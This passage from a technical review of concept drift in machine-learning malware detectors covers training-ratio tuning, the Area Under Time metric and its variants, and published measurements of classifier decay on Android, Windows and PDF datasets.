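1. Choose a target, which can be F1, precision or recall, and a limit on the errors that might result. The limit applies to the overall error rate if the target is F1, to the false positive rate if it is recall, and to the share of missed malware if it is precision.
2. Set aside the last four months of the training year for validation, with a realistic 10% malware.
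3. Train a classifier on 10% malware and average its monthly validation scores.
4. Remove some goodware to raise the training share by a small step, such as five percentage points, and retrain. Keep the benign apps that the classifier finds hardest to judge, since they say most about where the boundary should be.
5. Repeat up to a share of 50%, and select the share with the best validation score among those that respect the error limit.
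6. Apply that share to the whole training year and train the final classifier.

They tuned three classifiers for F1 with an error limit of 10% and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Precision, recall and F1 are averages over the 24 test months:

| Classifier | Malware in training | False alarms | Missed malware | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10% | 965 | 3,851 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
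| DREBIN, tuned | 25% | 2,156 | 2,815 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 274 | 5,689 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| MaMaDroid, tuned | 50% | 4,160 | 2,689 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | 10% | 968 | 3,291 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, tuned | 25% | 2,284 | 2,346 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

MaMaDroid gained the most, catching 3,000 more malicious apps but raising 3,886 more false alarms. The neural network's F1 hardly changed. The share chosen using four months of validation data wasn't always the best one for the next two years. DREBIN reached an F1 of 0.64 when trained on 50% malware, the share the algorithm had selected for recall.

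The gains were smaller over a longer period. In the extended study, Pendlebury and colleagues let malware make up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the training set and tested on four years of apps. Tuning raised DREBIN's F1 only from 0.50 to 0.51. The tuned classifier caught 2,842 more malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms. DeepDrebin's F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53, with about one extra false alarm for each additional malicious app it caught. On the Windows programs in EMBER, tuning raised average F1 from 0.80 to 0.83, and on the PDF files from 0.97 to 0.98.

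An error limit that holds during validation may not hold later. When Pendlebury and colleagues tuned DREBIN for recall in the extended study, they set a 5% limit on the false positive rate. Over the four test years, the selected classifier raised 48,891 false alarms on roughly 181,000 benign apps, a rate of about 27%.

The benefit of tuning also depends on how common malware is in practice. In the two-year test, tuning for F1 raised DREBIN's false positive rate from about 1.5% to 3.3%. If 1% of apps are malware, the formula and the recall figures in the table give an F1 of about 0.32 before tuning and 0.25 after. Tuning that helps at 10% malware would therefore do harm at 1%, so the validation set needs a realistic share of malware, as the test set does.

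## Summarising performance over time

A temporal split produces a separate score for each slot of the test period. Two years of monthly slots give 24 scores each for F1, precision and recall. Anyone comparing several classifiers will want to summarise these scores, and each way of summarising them suits a different decision.

### How large a slot should be

Pendlebury and colleagues suggest monthly slots for a two-year test and weekly slots for a six-month test, provided that each slot has enough files. Their rule of thumb of 1,000 apps per slot is fairly loose. At 10% malware, 1,000 apps include only 100 malicious ones, and recall depends on those alone. If a slot has $m$ independent malicious files and the true recall is $r$, the standard error of the measured recall is

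$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}.$$

With $m = 100$ malicious apps and a recall of $r = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.05, so chance alone could easily produce any value between 0.40 and 0.60. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either side takes about 384 malicious apps, which means testing 3,840 apps at 10% malware or 38,400 at 1%. Large malware families widen the range because their members are not independent. The original *TESSERACT* dataset has about 354 malicious apps in an average month, so a change of a few points from one month to the next may be due to chance.

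Small slots add less error to an average over the whole test period. If each of 24 slots has an independent error of 0.05, their mean has an error of about 0.01. The exception is a slot with hardly any malware. If it has none, recall is undefined, and F1 is either zero or undefined however good the classifier is. Chow and colleagues found that Transcendent has only 75 apps for December 2016, and they also reported results without that month. At a 10% share, seven or eight of those apps would be malicious. Another solution is to merge such a slot with its neighbour.

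### Point and cumulative estimates

A point estimate uses only the files in one slot, while a cumulative estimate uses all files from the start of the test period to the end of that slot. If the training period is $[0, W)$ and each slot has length $\Delta$, the point estimate for slot $k$ covers $[W+(k-1)\Delta,\; W+k\Delta)$ and the cumulative estimate covers $[W,\; W+k\Delta)$.

The table shows both for an invented classifier. The test set has 10,000 apps, 10% of them malware in every quarter.

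| Quarter | Apps | Malware | Malware caught | False alarms | F1, point | F1, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 400 | 360 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

By the fourth quarter the classifier misses 70% of malware, but the cumulative F1 is still 0.77 because it includes the good results from earlier in the year. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore recommend point estimates. They accept cumulative estimates for smoothing a noisy curve, but warn that these can mislead if reported alone when some time slots have few files.

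### Area Under Time

To condense the curve into one number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced Area Under Time (AUT), the normalised area under the curve of point estimates. If the scores in the $N$ slots are $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_N$, then

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}+\frac{s_2+s_3}{2}+\cdots+\frac{s_{N-1}+s_N}{2}\right).$$

Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores. For the invented classifier, the three terms are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50, and their average is 0.70. AUT lies between 0 and 1 if the underlying score does. It works equally well for precision or recall, so a report should name the score and the period, as in AUT($F_1$, 24 months).

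The plain mean of the four quarterly scores is 0.675. AUT is higher because the first and last slots each belong to only one pair of neighbours, which gives them half the weight of the others. If $m$ is the plain mean and $e$ is the average of the first and last scores, the difference is

$$\mathrm{AUT} - m = \frac{m-e}{N-1}.$$

In this example, the difference between the two summaries is (0.675 − 0.60) / 3 = 0.025. With 24 monthly slots the divisor is 23, so the two are usually almost the same. With only four slots, giving the last one half weight can noticeably reduce the effect of a late collapse in performance.

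AUT measures average performance over time, although Pendlebury and colleagues describe it as a measure of robustness to time decay. A classifier that scores 0.70 in every quarter can have the same AUT as one that falls from 0.90 to 0.30. So can a classifier that improves from 0.30 to 0.90, since reversing the curve doesn't change the area under it. A company that plans to use a classifier for a full year would probably prefer the steady one, while a company that retrains every quarter should take the one that starts at 0.90. Neither can choose from AUT alone, so a report has to include the curve as well.

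A slope can supplement AUT where there is no room for every curve. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested this for classifiers with similar AUT values. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) adopted the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of slots. For the invented classifier, the six pairs give slopes of −0.10 three times, −0.20, −0.25 and −0.40, so the median is −0.15 per quarter. The steady classifier has a slope of zero.

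Using the median keeps a single bad month from distorting the slope, but it can also hide a real collapse at the end of the test. In a 24-month test, only 45 of the 276 pairs of months include either of the last two, so the median would hardly move even if the classifier failed completely in both.

### How AUT changed a ranking

In their original study, Pendlebury and colleagues compared three classifiers, of which MaMaDroid had the highest published F1, at 0.99. After they corrected the share of malware, DREBIN and a deep neural network scored about the same in cross-validation, and MaMaDroid scored lower. On later apps spanning 24 months, the network had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, while MaMaDroid had the lowest, 0.32, despite its high published F1.

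The AUT ranking also depends on the length of the test. DREBIN beat the network in the first few months, so Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that someone unable to retrain might start with DREBIN and switch to the network later. When they extended the test to four years on a new dataset, they also calculated AUT for shorter windows within it. The classifiers had trained only on apps from 2014:

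| Test period | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 months | 0.50 | 0.49 |

DeepDrebin was ahead in only one of the four years. (For the first two years combined, the paper gives DeepDrebin's AUT as both 0.62 and 0.64, against 0.61 for DREBIN.) Pendlebury and colleagues therefore said that their earlier finding that the deep network was more robust does not hold consistently over a longer test.

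The four-year figure of about 0.50 is also a poor guide to either classifier's performance at any particular time. Both scored above 0.70 in the first three months and below 0.15 in the last three. A tester choosing a classifier that will be replaced after six months should calculate AUT over only the first six months after training.

### Lucky splits

An AUT value comes from one training period and one test period. Another pair might give a different result, for instance because the data changed less between them. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. To measure it, they trained classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested each one on the following year. On Transcendent, the AUT values for F1 were:

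| Classifier | 2014 → 2015 | 2015 → 2016 | 2016 → 2017 | 2017 → 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

A paper that tested only on data from 2018 could have presented MalScan as the best of these four classifiers, although it was far behind DREBIN in the three earlier tests. Most classifiers varied less on APIGraph. DREBIN's AUT there ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, but MalScan's rose from 0.66 to 0.87 in the last test.

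Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over such rolling splits, a pair of numbers they call Average AUT. If the dataset covers $L$ months, each training period lasts $n_T$ months and each test lasts $n_E$ months, with $n_E \ge n_T$, the number of splits is

$$k = \left\lfloor\frac{L-n_E}{n_T}\right\rfloor.$$

Six years of data allow five splits with one year of training and one year of testing. With two-year tests they allow four, and the test periods overlap. If the tests are shorter than the training periods, each split starts one test length after the previous one, rather than one training length, so the training periods overlap and no test month is skipped. A company that trains on the last 12 months and retrains every three months could get 20 splits from the same six years.

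Average AUT is the right summary for choosing a method, since a method has to work on whatever data comes from the next training period. It is less informative about a particular trained classifier and doesn't show long-term decay. DREBIN's mean AUT of 0.72 applies with yearly retraining. In the four-year test without retraining, on a dataset of the same size from the same years, its AUT was 0.50.

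Four splits are also too few to separate classifiers that perform similarly. Chow and colleagues concluded that DREBIN did slightly better than DeepDrebin on Transcendent, by 0.72 to 0.70, and was more stable. But without the test on 2017, the average difference is only about 0.003. The standard deviations in the table were calculated by dividing by the number of splits, and the usual correction for a small sample would make them about 15% larger. They describe how much the results varied and are not margins of error for the mean, because neighbouring splits share data. For example, the apps from 2015 are the test set in one split and the training set in the next.

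When average AUT values are close, Chow and colleagues also ask for the individual values, so that readers can check whether one classifier performs better in most years or only in one. Few researchers have provided this information. Only seven of the 42 Android datasets that Chow and colleagues surveyed came with results for different temporal splits.

### Weighting by the number of files

AUT ignores how many files each slot contains. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, illustrate the problem with two slots. One has two files and an F1 of 0, and the other has 100 files and an F1 of 0.8. The AUT is 0.4, although nearly all the evidence comes from the better slot. They propose weighting each slot's F1 by its number of files. If slot $i$ has $n_i$ of the $n$ test files,

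$$T = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}F_{1,i}.$$

In their example this gives 0.78. For the invented classifier with slots of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 apps, it gives

$$0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.77.$$

That is higher than the AUT of 0.70 because most of the apps date from the quarters in which the classifier did well. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged apps plus the number of malicious apps, so pooling all the apps weights each slot's F1 by that sum. In this example, the sum is 20% of the apps in every quarter, which is why the score also equals the final cumulative F1. If a decaying classifier flags fewer and fewer apps, its bad slots count for less in the pooled score than in the score weighted by number of apps.

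Weighting is appropriate when slot sizes reflect the classifier's real workload. For example, a company that has kept every file its scanner received over a year can use the weighted score to summarise performance across those files. But in many research datasets, slot sizes reflect how someone collected the data. Ponte and colleagues divided their later test files into ten four-month slots, from January 2019 to April 2022. The last slot has 18,864 of about 43,500 files, so it receives 43% of the weight, whereas AUT would give it less than 6%. The slot is this large at least partly because the dataset's creator gathered the files in January and April 2022, so its weight may not reflect how much those four months mattered to users.

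The two-file example is also a weaker objection to AUT than it seems, because no tester should score a slot with two files separately. If every slot is large enough, differences between AUT and the weighted score are no longer mainly noise, and the choice between them depends on whether the tester wants each month or each file to count equally. When slots are equal in size, as with the fixed weekly quotas in EMBER2024, the weighted score is the plain mean.

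### False alarms at a fixed threshold

These summaries usually condense F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms. In *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) compared a linear support vector machine with a classifier that labelled each app by its three most similar training apps. They trained both on Android apps from 2015 and tested them on apps from 2016. The F1 curves were similar, but the second classifier had higher precision and lower recall. A phone manufacturer worried about false alarms might therefore prefer the second, while a bank worried about missed malware might prefer the first.

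The differences can be large. In the four-year test, these three classifiers had almost the same AUT for F1:

| Classifier | AUT | False alarms | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.50 | 3,201 | 13,251 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.49 | 4,711 | 13,180 |
| DREBIN, tuned for F1 | 0.51 | 12,053 | 10,409 |

On roughly 181,000 benign apps, the false positive rates were about 1.8%, 2.6% and 6.7%. These overall rates don't show when the false alarms occurred. Pendlebury and colleagues point out that two classifiers with similar totals can have different AUT values for precision, because AUT depends on how the errors are spread over the months.

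Ponte and colleagues let 24 of their 30 detectors decide by majority vote. To imitate a company that has to fix its alarm threshold in advance, they set the threshold for the other six once, at a false positive rate of 1%, and kept it for all later slots. That is the right procedure, but readers can't tell from the weighted F1 whether the false positive rate stayed at 1%. Resetting the threshold in every slot to keep the rate at 1% would be worse because it requires the labels of the files under test.

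The most useful supplement is a pair of curves showing recall and the false positive rate in each slot at the original threshold. Suppose a company scans 10,000 benign files a month and its analysts can investigate 150 false alarms in that time. They can keep up until the false positive rate passes 1.5%, and the false positive curve shows the month in which that happens.

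## How much decay has been measured

Measured decay in classifiers that are not retrained during the test ranges from almost none over twelve weeks to a loss of at least half the F1 score over several years. Much of this range comes from differences between the tests in platform, features, share of malware and baseline.

### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

Haque and colleagues trained four classifiers on the LAMDA apps from 2013 and 2014: LightGBM, XGBoost, a linear support vector machine and a neural network. LightGBM and XGBoost build decision trees in sequence so that each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. All four classifiers used the same 4,561 features, strings of the kind DREBIN collects.

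Haque and colleagues left the last month of each training year out of training and used it as a baseline. They then tested the classifiers on apps from 2016 and 2017 and on apps from 2018 to 2025. (AndroZoo had no usable entries for 2015.) They borrowed this design from AnoShift, a benchmark for detecting anomalies in network traffic. The scores are averages over five runs and over the years in each period:

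| Classifier | F1, held-out months | F1, 2016–2017 | F1, 2018–2025 | Missed malware, held-out months | Missed malware, 2016–2017 | Missed malware, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 2% | 51% | 64% |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 3% | 52% | 64% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 2% | 54% | 68% |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 5% | 56% | 70% |

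LightGBM's false positive rate fell over the same periods, from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%. Almost all of its decay therefore came from missed malware, as it did for DREBIN and MaMaDroid under a temporal split.

The baseline F1 score of 0.97 is higher than it would have been in an app store, even in 2014, because 48% of the apps from the two training years are malware. Recalculating precision from LightGBM's average recall and false positive rate, with malware held at 10% of apps, gives F1 scores of roughly 0.88, 0.60 and 0.49. The fall is then 0.39 instead of 0.50, which is still large.

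The choice of features also affects these results. Haque and colleagues built their feature list from apps of every year, including the test years, and dropped strings that were very rare across the whole dataset. This filter could remove a string that was fairly common in 2013 but soon disappeared, while strings that stayed in use would pass. The classifiers may therefore look more durable than they would have with a list drawn up in 2014.

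A stricter filter that kept only 925 features raised the neural network's F1 on 2018–2025 data from 0.48 to 0.53, but it also raised the support vector machine's false positive rate on 2016–2017 data from 4.7% to 17.1%. A looser filter that kept 25,460 features left LightGBM's F1 on 2018–2025 data at 0.47.

### Why the years differ so much

LightGBM's F1 averaged 0.59 across 2016 and 2017, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Because the average covers only two years and runs differed little, each year's F1 must lie about one standard deviation from the mean, at about 0.88 in one year and 0.31 in the other. Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, so 2016 had the higher score.

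The same calculation for recall gives about 80% in 2016 and 19% in 2017. These estimates also reproduce the published precision and accuracy, so they are probably close to the true values. LightGBM lost about a tenth of its F1 in the first two years after training and most of the rest in the third.

ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of malware or on the alarm threshold, fell just as abruptly. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 0.5. LightGBM's average for the two years was 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.24, which implies about 0.98 in 2016 and 0.50 in 2017. No choice of threshold would have made it a useful detector in 2017. The neural network did better, at roughly 0.94 and 0.72, although the two classifiers had similar F1 scores.

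The trouble in 2017 was not confined to LAMDA. In the extended *TESSERACT* study, Kan and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and kept malware near 10% throughout the test, so changes in the class ratio can't explain much of its curve. Its average F1 in each quarter was:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
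| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2018 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

DREBIN also did badly in early 2017, then recovered to 0.55 before collapsing at the end of 2018. A test that stopped in September 2018 would have shown a partial recovery, whereas three more months of testing would have shown that the classifier had nearly stopped working. Both datasets use apps from AndroZoo and the same detection threshold for labels, so they are not independent evidence about 2017. Labels from that year are also the least stable in LAMDA.

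Scores on LAMDA rose again after 2018 and stayed higher from 2019 to 2022. They dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024, but by then the dataset contained very little malware. The average for 2018–2025 gives every year the same weight, so the 23 malicious apps from 2025 count as much as the 46,355 from 2020.

This alone lowers the average considerably. At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the 44,640 benign apps from 2025 would cause about 580 false alarms, so LightGBM's F1 for that year would be only 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious apps. If its F1 for 2025 was close to zero, its average for the other seven years was about 0.54, compared with the published average of 0.47 for all eight.

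LAMDA is strong evidence that classifiers trained on data from 2013 and 2014 decayed badly, but weak evidence that they kept decaying after 2017. Average recall fell further, from 49% to 36%, but the false positive rate also fell, and LightGBM's average ROC AUC rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78.

Haque and colleagues also ran the four classifiers on APIGraph, training on 2012 data. LightGBM's F1 was 0.86 on 2013 data, 0.67 on 2014 data and 0.68 on average from 2015 to 2018. They conclude that LAMDA contains stronger drift. That may be true, but the baselines differ. The LAMDA baseline uses data from the training years, while the APIGraph baseline uses data from the year after training, when LightGBM was already missing 22% of malware.

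LAMDA's larger standard deviations have also been cited as a sign of stronger drift. But in the period just after the baseline, APIGraph has only one test year, which can't show variation between years, while LAMDA has two.

### Static, dynamic and graph features

DREBIN's features describe an app's code and manifest, and attackers can disguise both. Behaviour might be harder to disguise, so features that record it could stay useful for longer. *McNdroid* tests this with 858,859 apps, each described by three kinds of features. Static features resemble DREBIN's. Dynamic features record the network connections, file operations and other activity of an app running in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. Graph features summarise which functions call which, as MaMaDroid's did.

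The experiments trained each classifier on apps from 2013 only. The benchmark labels its 2014 test "IID", but those apps come from the year after training, so the scores already include some drift. LightGBM's average F1 scores were:

| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| Dynamic | 0.852 | 0.347 | 0.253 |
| Graph | 0.915 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
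| Static and graph together | 0.919 | 0.395 | 0.480 |

Classifiers using dynamic features started with lower scores than those using static features and did not hold up better over time. One possible reason is that a sandbox records only what an app does while being watched, and malware may wait for a particular bank's app, a server command or a certain country before it acts. The neural network was an exception, scoring 0.32 with dynamic features and 0.28 with static ones on data from 2018–2025.

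Combining static and graph features didn't help LightGBM on apps from 2016–2017, but it raised F1 on the later apps by 0.12. It improved five of the six classifiers on apps from 2018–2025, although the support vector machine gained less than 0.01. The neural network's F1 fell from 0.28 to 0.16. Using more kinds of features can therefore slow decay, but it doesn't always.

The main results in *McNdroid* make combined features look somewhat better than this, because they show the best combination for each classifier in each test period. For LightGBM, the best combination was different in every period. A developer in 2013 would have had to choose one without seeing the later results.

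In another test, the classifiers were trained on all three kinds of features and then tested with one kind removed. Removing the static features made F1 collapse in nearly every test year. Removing the dynamic features did little harm, and in several years F1 rose slightly. This test measures how much a trained classifier relies on each kind of feature. A classifier trained without static features might have done better.

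The benchmark includes only the apps for which all three kinds of feature extraction succeeded, 858,859 out of about 1.5 million. It therefore leaves out apps that break analysis tools, including some designed to do so. The share of malware also varies from 62% in 2020 to about 1.3% in 2025, so the averages for 2018–2025 have much the same problem as LAMDA's.

With static features, LightGBM scored 0.40 on 2016–2017 in *McNdroid* and 0.59 in LAMDA, although both datasets draw on AndroZoo and use the same detection threshold. In LAMDA, the classifier had an extra year of training data and a feature list that drew on later apps, whereas *McNdroid* took its static features from the 2013 training apps alone. The two experiments also kept different apps, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed to the gap of almost 0.2 in apparent decay.

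### Windows programs and PDF files

Ponte and colleagues compared 30 Windows detectors that all trained on the same files. They retrieved about 750,000 programs from the 2017 version of EMBER and divided them at random, with 80% for training and 10% for the first test. For the later test they used about 43,500 programs from another dataset, Speakeasy, and weighted each period's F1 by its number of files. Five of the detectors show the range:

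| Detector | What it examines | F1, random split | F1, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | Features chosen by experts, such as header fields and imported functions | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv | About 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| BBDnn | About 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | About 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | The file's bytes arranged as a greyscale image | 0.97 | 0.52 |

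EmberGBDT uses decision trees, and the other four are neural networks. Most of the remaining detectors are versions of these networks modified to resist small changes to a file.

On the random split, 26 of the 30 detectors had an F1 of at least 0.91. On the later files, those 26 ranged from 0.45 to 0.78, and only six reached 0.60. MalConv came second on the random split and tied for 21st on the later files. The F1 scores of EmberGBDT and MalConv did not differ meaningfully on the random split, but on the later files EmberGBDT kept about four fifths of its F1 and MalConv about half.

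The share of the loss due to time is harder to determine because the later files came from a different collection and the balance of malware and goodware changed from period to period. Speakeasy's creator had sorted the malware in that collection into just seven types. One of the weakest detectors improved from 0.27 to 0.43, which ageing can't explain. Isolating the effect of time would require older files from the Speakeasy source or newer files from the EMBER source.

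The dates are uncertain too. Ponte and colleagues used the timestamp inside each program, which its author can forge, and discarded implausible values. They looked for a better date on VirusTotal but found only a third of the programs there, and many of the submission dates were later than the day Speakeasy's creator collected the files. Misdated files blur the differences between periods, which may be one reason the six best detectors fluctuated rather than declining steadily. The comparison between detectors is more reliable than the measured size of the drop, because all 30 were tested on the same files with the same dates.

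The case studies in the extended *TESSERACT* study suggest that concept drift is less pronounced in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. Before any tuning, Kan and colleagues measured an average F1 over time of 0.80 for the Windows programs and 0.97 for the PDF files, compared with 0.50 for DREBIN on Android.

The difference in class ratios makes the PDF result more impressive. Only 6.5% of the PDF files were malicious, so a classifier with a precision and recall of 0.97 would have a false positive rate of about 0.2%. The Windows test set was about 37% malware, and the same classifier would have scored lower at 10%, so the Windows score is harder to interpret. Each result also comes from a single dataset, which might contain an unusually uniform set of attacks.

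### Twelve weeks after training

For a company that updates its classifier every few months, decay in the first weeks matters more than decay in the fifth year. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on 52 weeks of EMBER2024 and tested it on the following 12 weeks, with equal numbers of malicious and benign files. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.997 and caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They conclude that their features resist drift over short periods, and say their experiments challenge conventional wisdom about drift and evasive malware.

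The test had no random-split baseline and no separate scores for early and late weeks, so it doesn't measure decay directly. But the ROC AUC was so close to its maximum of 1 that it can't have fallen much. Recall could have fallen more, by up to 5.5 points, at the threshold a company might use. Joyce and colleagues set that threshold using the test results, which a company can't do.

DREBIN seemed to decay faster than the classifier trained on EMBER2024 over a similar period. Its average F1 in the first three months was 0.75, against 0.85 in cross-validation. Part of that gap comes from the smaller training set in the temporal split. The two tests also differ in platform, and EMBER2024 supplied 2.6 million training files whose labels had at least a month to stabilize.

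Performance also varied by file type. When Joyce and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each format, ROC AUC was 0.998 for 32-bit Windows programs, 0.991 for PDF files and 0.987 for Android apps. The Android classifier used only general features such as byte counts and text patterns, not the permissions and API calls that DREBIN uses. Its lower score is therefore not evidence that Android malware changed more during those weeks.

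New families were rare in the test period. Joyce and colleagues found 75 families with at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set. These families had 2,709 files, or 0.9% of the test malware. Even if the classifier had missed all of these files, its overall recall would have fallen by less than a percentage point. The true share of new malware was higher, because this count leaves out smaller families and files without a family label.

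Joyce and colleagues tested the classifier on the 2,709 files from these families together with all 303,000 benign test files. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) was 0.90 for the new families, compared with 0.997 for the full test set. They conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families.

That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the two numbers, because malware makes up half of the full test set and only 0.9% of the new-family test. At the threshold that catches 94.5% of malware with 1% false positives, precision would be 0.99 on the full set and 0.46 on the new-family test, even if the new families were as easy to detect as the old ones. A fair comparison would test the classifier on 2,709 files from familiar families with the same benign files, or report recall on the new families at the original threshold.

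The challenge set, which contains malware that no VirusTotal engine flagged at first, gives firmer evidence of difficulty. The classifier's PR AUC on this set was 0.57, though the low share of malware again lowers this figure. Joyce and colleagues warn that ROC AUC can look too favourable when malware is rare, but it is the better measure for comparing test sets with different shares of malware. ROC AUC fell from 0.997 on the regular test set to 0.954 on the challenge set. The chance that the classifier ranks a random benign file as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

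Performance on the challenge files reflects evasion rather than age, because the files come from all 64 weeks and many are as old as the training data. The results show that a classifier can do very well on newer files in general and still struggle with malware that existing scanners miss.

### Why there is no standard rate of decay

The main results that allow a comparison between a baseline and later files are:

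| Source and classifier | Training files | Later test files | Malware in later test | Baseline F1 | Later F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues, LightGBM | Android, 2013–2014 | 2018–2025 | 0.05–48%, by year | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| *McNdroid*, LightGBM with static features | Android, 2013 | 2018–2025 | 1.3–62%, by year | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Kan and colleagues, DREBIN | Android, 2014 | 2015–2018 | About 10% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
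| Ponte and colleagues, EmberGBDT | Windows, up to 2017 | 2019–2022 | Varies by period | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Ponte and colleagues, MalConv | Windows, up to 2017 | 2019–2022 | Varies by period | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Dividing each loss by the number of years would give a misleading annual rate, if only because the baselines differ. Ponte and colleagues used a random split, Haque and colleagues used held-out months from the training years, and *McNdroid* used the following year. A later baseline already includes some of the decay, so the remaining loss looks smaller.

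An annual rate also assumes that decay is steady. In LAMDA, LightGBM lost about 0.10 of F1 by 2016 and about another 0.56 in the next year, and later scores partly recovered. The average loss per year would have been a poor forecast for almost any of those years. The rate also depends on the classifier as well as the malware, since EmberGBDT lost 0.21 and MalConv lost 0.47 on identical files.

In all the Android results, classifiers left unchanged for several years missed far more malware, while false alarms at the original threshold stayed comparatively rare. The size of the loss is less certain for Windows because the best evidence of a large drop also involves a change of data source.

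These figures do not apply to other security tasks, such as detecting network intrusions, phishing pages, vulnerable code or prompts that try to bypass an AI model's safeguards. Attackers adapt in most of those areas too, but the inputs, the labels and the effort needed to change an attack are different, so decay has to be measured on data from each task.

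## Finding out what has changed

A classifier's score may fall because of a change in the malware, the goodware, the labels or the method of collecting files, and the score alone doesn't show which. Knowing the cause helps developers decide what to fix and helps readers judge whether a published drop reflects a change in malware generally or something particular to one dataset.

### Checking the errors, the labels and the software

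The easiest check is to plot recall and the false positive rate separately at the original threshold. If both stay steady while F1 falls, malware has become rarer in the test set. A rising false positive rate suggests that the goodware has changed. If recall falls, the classifier is missing a larger share of the malware, which was the main problem in the Android tests on LAMDA and in *TESSERACT*.

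Changes in the labels can also change the score. To find out how much, a tester can keep the classifier's original verdicts and score them twice, first with labels from the original scans and then with labels from new ones. The files and verdicts are identical, so any difference comes from the labels. Rescanning the training files as well shows whether antivirus engines now label them differently.

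It's also worth running some old files through the current feature-extraction software. If a fixed classifier's verdicts on these files change, the software must be extracting different features.

### Measuring the turnover of families

Missed malware may belong to new families or to new variants of families from the training set. Family overlap, the measure that Chow and colleagues used to compare APIGraph with Transcendent, helps to tell these cases apart and doesn't depend on any classifier or set of features. Let $D$ be the test malware and $D_{\text{ref}}$ the training malware, with each sample written as a pair $(x,y)$ of a program and its family. The overlap is

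$$\Phi(D, D_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\left|\{(x,y) \in D : \text{family } y \text{ occurs in } D_{\text{ref}}\}\right|}{|D|}.$$

If 350 of a month's 500 malicious apps belong to families in the training set, the overlap is 0.70. A steady decline in this overlap, as in Transcendent, means that new families are replacing old ones.

With the recall on each group, a tester can work out how much of a fall comes from turnover. Overall recall is

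$$r = \Phi\, r_{\text{known}} + (1-\Phi)\, r_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the overlap (the share of malware samples that come from known families) falls from 0.90 to 0.70, recall on known families falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and recall on new families stays at 0.40. Overall recall then falls from 0.85 to 0.68, a drop of 0.17. The change in overlap accounts for 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.10 of the drop, and the lower recall on known families accounts for the other 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07.

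The overlap does not account for variants within a family, because a single training sample is enough to make a family "known". It also depends on family labels, which are often missing. LAMDA contains more than 150,000 malicious apps without a family label, about 40% of its malware. If a tester leaves these apps out, the overlap describes only the other 60%. If each is counted as a new family, the overlap cannot be much above 0.6.

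Even so, LAMDA's labels suggest that malware families turn over quickly. Haque and colleagues found that only ten of the 1,380 families appear in every year of the dataset up to 2024. Some of the others may have survived in numbers too small to appear in the sample, especially in 2024, when the dataset contains little malware.

### Two families behind one decline

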